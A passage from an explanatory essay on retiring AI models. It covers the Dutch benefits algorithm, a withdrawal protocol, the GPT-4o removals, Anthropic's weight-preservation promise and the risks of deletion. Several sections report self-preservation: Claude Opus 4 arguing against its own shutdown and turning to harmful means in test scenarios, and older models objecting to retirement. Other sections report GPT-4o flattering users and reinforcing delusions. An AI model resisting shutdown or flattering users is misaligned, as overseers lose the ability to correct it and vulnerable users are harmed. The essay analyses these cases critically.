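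The Dutch case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The algorithm was already out of use when the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The algorithm was only one cause of the harm, since officials made and enforced the decisions, but switching it off did not repair any of that harm.

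To deal with what remains, Frimpong proposes a protocol for the organisation that used the system. It has 13 steps, numbered from 0.

| Step | What the organisation does | Evidence it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what triggers a withdrawal and formally authorises it | Signed decision and risk threshold |
| 1 | Preserves the system's past outputs and the decisions based on them | Archived outputs, decision logs and data |
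| 2 | Records what the system was for and how people really used it | Intended use, list of users and where it ran |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses | Incident list and summary of causes |
| 4 | Checks whether the system's outputs have distorted other records | History of the data and report on contamination |
| 5 | Looks for routines that still assume the system exists | Comparison of procedures before and after |
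| 6 | Tests whether staff can do the work without it | Interviews and list of training gaps |
| 7 | Looks for lost trust and for people it excluded or treated unfairly | Complaints and review of who was affected |
| 8 | Lets people challenge past decisions and seek correction | Appeals channel, deadlines and outcomes |
| 9 | Names someone responsible for the remaining risks | Named officer and list of duties |
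| 10 | Repairs procedures, data and skills | Register of repairs and proof of retraining |
| 11 | Tells the public and those affected what failed and what has changed | Notices and briefings |
| 12 | Uses the lessons in later purchases and audits | Final review and revised contract terms |

Step 1 is the most urgent for an organisation that rents its model. If a patient's family asks in 2029 why the tool rated a heart attack as minor, the hospital will have only what it saved before April 30, because it can no longer run the same message through the old model.

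Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol. The Amazon and Dutch cases happened long before it existed, so they show why someone might want it but not whether it works. Nobody can yet say how long the 13 steps take or which of them find real problems. The full list seems excessive for a tool that drafts marketing emails, but Frimpong mainly intends it for higher-stakes uses such as hiring, credit and public services.

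Frimpong also doubts that organisations will adopt the protocol voluntarily. An organisation that documents its failures and names a responsible person creates evidence that others can use against it, while competitors that keep quiet avoid that risk. Frimpong suggests that regulators and large buyers require the protocol, with some legal protection for honest disclosure, similar to that for people who report safety problems in aviation. Without that protection, the organisations with the least to hide would be the most likely to use the protocol.

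### Rules a provider could publish in advance

The amount of notice customers get before a model is retired now depends mostly on the provider and the type of model. Basing it on the reason for retirement would make more sense. A dangerous model should be retired quickly, while a provider that only wants to free up servers can wait. The conditions and notice periods below are suggestions, not any company's policy.

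| Reason | Condition the provider could publish | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Too much risk | The model exceeds the provider's risk limit, and 30 days of repairs have failed | None, since access is already suspended |
| A fault nobody can repair | An outside evaluator confirms that filters and further training leave too many errors | 30 days, with the affected feature turned off |
| End of support | The provider will stop updating the model's safeguards | 6 months, with updates until the last day |
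| A safer replacement | The new model does better on published safety tests and has been on sale for 3 months | 6 months |
| Cost or capacity | Use has fallen below a published level | 6 months, or 12 for safety-critical customers |

Providers would object most to the last row. Keeping an old model for a few hospitals ties up hardware that could serve many more people with a better one, and all customers would share the cost. The provider could instead charge those hospitals for the extra months, an option OpenAI offers some developers, but a small clinic may not be able to afford it.

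A more serious drawback of binding risk limits is that they give a company a reason to skip a test, or choose an easier one, if a bad result would force it to retire a profitable model. "Safer" is also hard to define when a new model refuses dangerous requests more often but gives worse medical advice. An outside evaluator could reduce both problems, but someone would still have to decide which kind of safety matters more for a model with millions of different uses.

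Minimum notice is much easier to make binding because anyone can count the days. OpenAI's published six months' notice didn't protect the customers who rely on GPT-4o. A notice period written into the contract, with compensation if the provider breaks it, would therefore protect a hospital better than a longer one on a web page. The contract would need an exception for real dangers, but a provider using it should have to name the danger, at least to a regulator. The contract should also treat rerouting requests to another model as a retirement, so that a customer who needs a particular model gets an error instead of an untested substitute.

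## What happens to a retired model and the people who relied on it?

A hospital can test a replacement model on old patient records, but people who talk to a chatbot for company or write with it every day have no comparable test. Some of them don't want a replacement at all, as OpenAI learned when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Anthropic now also asks its models about their own retirement.

### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT twice

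GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed it for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users posted petitions within hours. OpenAI brought the model back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

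OpenAI prepared better for the second removal. On January 29, 2026, it gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It had restored the model after the first removal because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. By then, users could choose a friendlier tone in newer models, and only 0.1% of users still picked GPT-4o on a given day.

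That 0.1% could be a lot of people, but OpenAI didn't say how many users it was counting. If 200 million people used ChatGPT on an average day (an invented figure), 0.1% would be 200,000. The number who used GPT-4o at all was probably higher, because someone who used it once a week would appear in only one day's count out of seven. Most users also couldn't select GPT-4o, because it was available only to those who paid. If 5% of users paid (also an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select the model.

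Users kept their old conversations, but newer models now answer in them, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3.

### What users said they lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the "#Keep4o" protest on X. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's writing style. About 27% described an emotional bond, and 6% described both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

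Other people thought the new model was worse. Among the Japanese and English comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one person had cried all morning, while another complained that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

Lai also looked at why private disappointment turned into a public campaign. Users' rights came up in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, against 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of them. Grief was about equally common whether or not a post mentioned choice. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger in August by keeping GPT-4o available for a few months, even if it couldn't have prevented the grief.

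Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. Some posts gave two reasons. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about switching to something else. Posting peaked around the February removal, so the notice and the new tone settings did not satisfy the campaigners.

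Both studies count posts by people who had already joined a campaign, so neither includes users who moved to GPT-5 without complaint. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged almost ten posts each. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

Some of the people most affected may also go unnoticed. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that people who grieve for a machine play down their distress because they expect ridicule, so a provider's checks after release may not detect it. Neither study of the protest measured users' health before and after the removal, so the studies don't show how much lasting harm it did.

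### Should a model go sooner if people depend on it?

In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports that he apologised for the phrasing but defended the reasoning. He argued that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. On this view, the campaign to save the model was a symptom of the problem, because people resisted its retirement after it had become so good at pleasing them.

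OpenAI described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". It had also rolled back one version of GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering. If a model is harming vulnerable people, each extra month of service adds to the harm, and their wish to keep it is a poor reason to continue.

But the campaign can't prove this, because people also protest when they lose something that was good for them. One user in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and a provider can't tell from such a post whether the user was recovering or becoming more isolated. If a provider treats protest as evidence of harm and silence as evidence that nobody needs the model, users have no way to make a case for keeping it.

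Dependence is also a reason to withdraw a model gradually, because dependent users are the most likely to suffer from a sudden loss. OpenAI had a milder measure available, since from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. Many campaigners hated this, but it reduced the risk in the conversations that worried OpenAI most and left GPT-4o available for writing and brainstorming. OpenAI could reasonably have retired GPT-4o by combining this rerouting with a fixed end date several months away.

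In its January announcement, OpenAI cited low use and better replacements, not danger. It also left GPT-4o in the API, where businesses could still build companion apps on it, so the company evidently didn't consider the model too dangerous to run.

### Which versions still run

"GPT-4o" is the name of several versions, which OpenAI is switching off one at a time.

| Version | End of service |
|---|---|
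| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | February 13, 2026, or April 3 inside business and education customers' custom GPTs |
| The updated ChatGPT version, offered in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest" | February 17, 2026 |
| The original API version of May 2024 | October 23, 2026 |
| The API versions of August and November 2024 | January 14, 2027 |

In early December 2026, developers could therefore still use two text versions, both from 2024. Neither is quite the model that the campaigners miss, because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT during 2025. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version. Developers lost the closest match in February, when OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

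Supporters are still campaigning for GPT-4o. On October 7, one called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights under a suitable licence but keep its training data and methods private, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). BlueBeba compared this to asking for the cooked dish without the recipe, and complained that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to release.

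Publishing GPT-4o's weights would cost OpenAI little and would end users' dependence on its decisions. But OpenAI could not undo the release, and the weights could reveal how it designs its models. Companion apps could also run GPT-4o without OpenAI's filters or its rerouting of emotional conversations. If GPT-4o did encourage unhealthy reliance, publishing it would be the worst way to satisfy the people who miss it. Paid access with those protections would carry less risk, although OpenAI would have to keep running the model.

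### What Anthropic promised in November 2025

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it. Staff ask about the model's development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcript with their own analysis. Anthropic doesn't promise to act on those preferences.

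Anthropic's first reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own shutdown, especially if the replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left no ethical option. The second and third reasons are the loss to users who value a particular model and to researchers who want to compare old models with new ones. The last, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

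Storing a retired model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping a model in service is much more expensive, and Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. For example, a hypothetical old model whose single slow copy needs eight processors at $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000 a year, even if nobody used it. Twenty such models would cost $2.8 million a year, not counting the pay of engineers who keep old software working on new machines.

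A large company could afford that if its customers accepted slow service, but fast and reliable access for everyone would cost far more. In *On Deprecations*, an essay from the research group Anima Labs, Tessera and Janus (2025) agree that maintenance is the larger cost. They propose that a nonprofit foundation or a small internal team take over old models, and that providers retire a model only when demand falls below a sustainable level. They note that when Anthropic retired one version of Claude Sonnet, it was still more popular than several newer models on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many providers.

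Other large providers have promised less. *When the Model Retires* (2026) compares the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic is the only one for which it mentions a commitment to keep old weights. OpenAI's published retirement schedule doesn't cover what happens to the weights. The company may well keep them, since storage is cheap, but users have no promise that it will.

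### Claude Opus 3's partial retirement

Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. All paying users of Anthropic's app can still use it, and developers can apply for API access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose it because many users and researchers were fond of its character, which the company describes as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues.

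In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic gave it a newsletter, Claude's Corner, for publishing weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review and post each essay without editing it, and they intend to block one only in unusual cases. Anthropic stresses that the essays aren't written on the company's behalf.

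Anthropic does not promise continued access or a newsletter for models other than Opus 3. It has since retired at least four more, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February and Claude Sonnet 4 in June, and its general commitment is only to preserve their weights, interview them and write a report. Basing the exception on affection is unfair if models do have interests, because a dull model's interests should count as much as a charming one's. Anthropic says that Opus 3 itself raised concerns about fairness when interviewed.

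For users and researchers, though, popularity is a sensible guide, because keeping one well-loved model helps more people than keeping three that nobody misses. OpenAI could have used the same arrangement for GPT-4o, but it had doubts about that model's effect on users, whereas Anthropic called Opus 3 its most aligned model at the time of its release.

### Can an interview show what a model wants?

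Anthropic admits that a model's answers can depend on the context, on whether the model believes the interview is genuine, and on how much it trusts the company. In the case of the newsletter, Opus 3 had said it wanted to share its reflections, but Anthropic's staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically. Language models often agree with suggestions, so its agreement is weak evidence that it wanted a blog in particular.

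In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral responses about its retirement. The responses included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did both. These were good ideas whether or not a model can want anything, and acting on them took few resources.

Anima Labs gets different answers, reporting that many Claude models, especially older ones, are strongly averse to retirement. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay written on the group's behalf, quotes Claude Opus 4 describing "a tightening" at the thought of ending. Newer models object much less. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. They may instead have learned a calmer attitude, since Anthropic sees training models to view retirement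 more positively as part of the solution.

An interview can't easily separate these explanations. A model that has no feelings about retirement and a model that has learned to hide them could give the same calm answer. Dramatic answers are no easier to interpret, because models learn from so much human writing about death. Tessera and Janus claim that "integrated and coherent" versions of a model nearly always dislike retirement. The claim risks being circular unless someone can judge coherence without considering how the model feels about retirement, since an interviewer could otherwise dismiss any contented model as incoherent.

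Researchers could at least test how much the interviewer affects the answers. They could ask a model about its retirement 200 times, describing it as a routine upgrade in half the interviews and as a death in the other half. If the model objects in 10 of the "upgrade" interviews and 85 of the "death" interviews, its answers mostly reflect the wording. If it objects in about 60 of each, the preference is more stable, though it could still be a habit from training with no experience behind it. Having critics such as Anima Labs conduct some of the interviews would also help, because Anthropic has an interest in hearing that its models are content.

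### Does keeping the weights make a model behave better?

Anthropic hopes a model will be less inclined to resist replacement if retirement is less final. For this to work, the model has to know about the promise, believe it and care about it. Anthropic has not published a comparison of how models behave with and without the promise, so its safety argument remains a hypothesis.

Claude Opus 4's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that storing a retired model's weights improves safety. The model objected most when its successor had different values. If that reflects a concern about what happens in the world, storing a copy doesn't address it, because the successor still makes all the decisions. Anthropic could test this by running the same scenario with no promise, with a promise to keep the weights, and with a successor that shares the old model's values. If only the last version reduced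 the bad behaviour, storage would have little value as a safety measure.

Tessera and Janus doubt the promise for another reason. A stored model forms no new relationships, and the communities around it break up or move on, so bringing it back years later wouldn't restore what it had. They add that a company that can bring a model back may never do so. Both points are fair, and the first applies equally to users. They support continued access, but they don't make storage worse than deletion.

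In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström rejects the safety argument altogether. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy because an AI model might otherwise do something dangerous, they should never have released that model. This is hard to dispute as a rule for future releases, but it doesn't help much with models already in use. A company can also keep those models' weights while training new models not to resist. It would be dangerous to treat the promise to keep weights as a substitute for that training, or for controls that work even if a model does resist.

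### When deletion may be safer

Häggström accepts much of the case for preservation but thinks it could sometimes be reckless. For example, a provider might discover months after release that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons, and shut it down. If the provider kept the weights, a thief could steal them, or another AI system could copy them out. Häggström thinks Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights in such a case, and that the case is likely enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise without an exception.

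The longer a model is stored, the greater the chance that someone will steal it. A hypothetical 1% chance of theft each year becomes about 5% over five years and 18% over 20. A model in service is usually more exposed than a stored one, though, because its weights sit on many connected servers. The danger from an old model may also shrink once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Deletion therefore protects the public most in the first years after someone discovers a dangerous ability.

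| What the provider does with the weights | What users and researchers get | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps serving the model | The same model | Copies on many connected servers |
| Gives access on request | The model, if the provider approves them | Fewer servers to protect |
| Stores them offline | Nothing for now, though staff can study the model or bring it back | Low each year, but it lasts as long as the storage |
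| Deletes them | Only saved records of past answers | None, if no copy survives |
| Publishes them | A copy they can run for good | No longer matters, since anyone can have them |

Deletion has drawbacks too. Investigators might need the model to find out how it acquired the ability and why earlier tests missed it, and victims might need it as evidence in court. It is also hard to be sure every copy is gone, as OpenAI learned when it tried to shut down its models after the Hugging Face break-in.

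A reader of Häggström's essay suggested, as a compromise, keeping the dangerous model on machines with no outside connection, letting safety researchers study it there, and setting a date for permanent deletion. That seems right for the rare model whose theft could cause a catastrophe. The provider could encrypt the copy and divide the key among several people so that no single employee could steal it. Theft of ordinary models such as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 3 would do far less damage, and their value to researchers and users favours keeping them.

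### When a regulator orders deletion

Regulators can force a provider to delete a model. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has done this because of how companies obtained their training data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission.

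Deleting only the photos or the children's records would have let the companies keep the benefit, because a model retains what it learned from them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that those regulators could also, in some cases, order a company to erase a model it had developed with unlawfully processed data.

These American orders concerned specialised products. Applying the same remedy to a large language model would be much more drastic, since the unlawful data might be a tiny part of its training data and millions of people might rely on the model. A regulator could instead fine the company, make it filter certain outputs, or require it to train the next version without the data. But if deletion is never a realistic threat, a company can take data unlawfully and treat the fine as a business expense.

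Anthropic didn't mention such orders in its promise, and it couldn't lawfully defy one by keeping the weights. Customers could then lose a model with far less notice than in a planned retirement, and be unable to run it again to examine a disputed answer. A regulator could reduce that harm by giving hospitals and similar customers time to switch models, and by letting a court hold a sealed copy until any lawsuits that depend on it are over.
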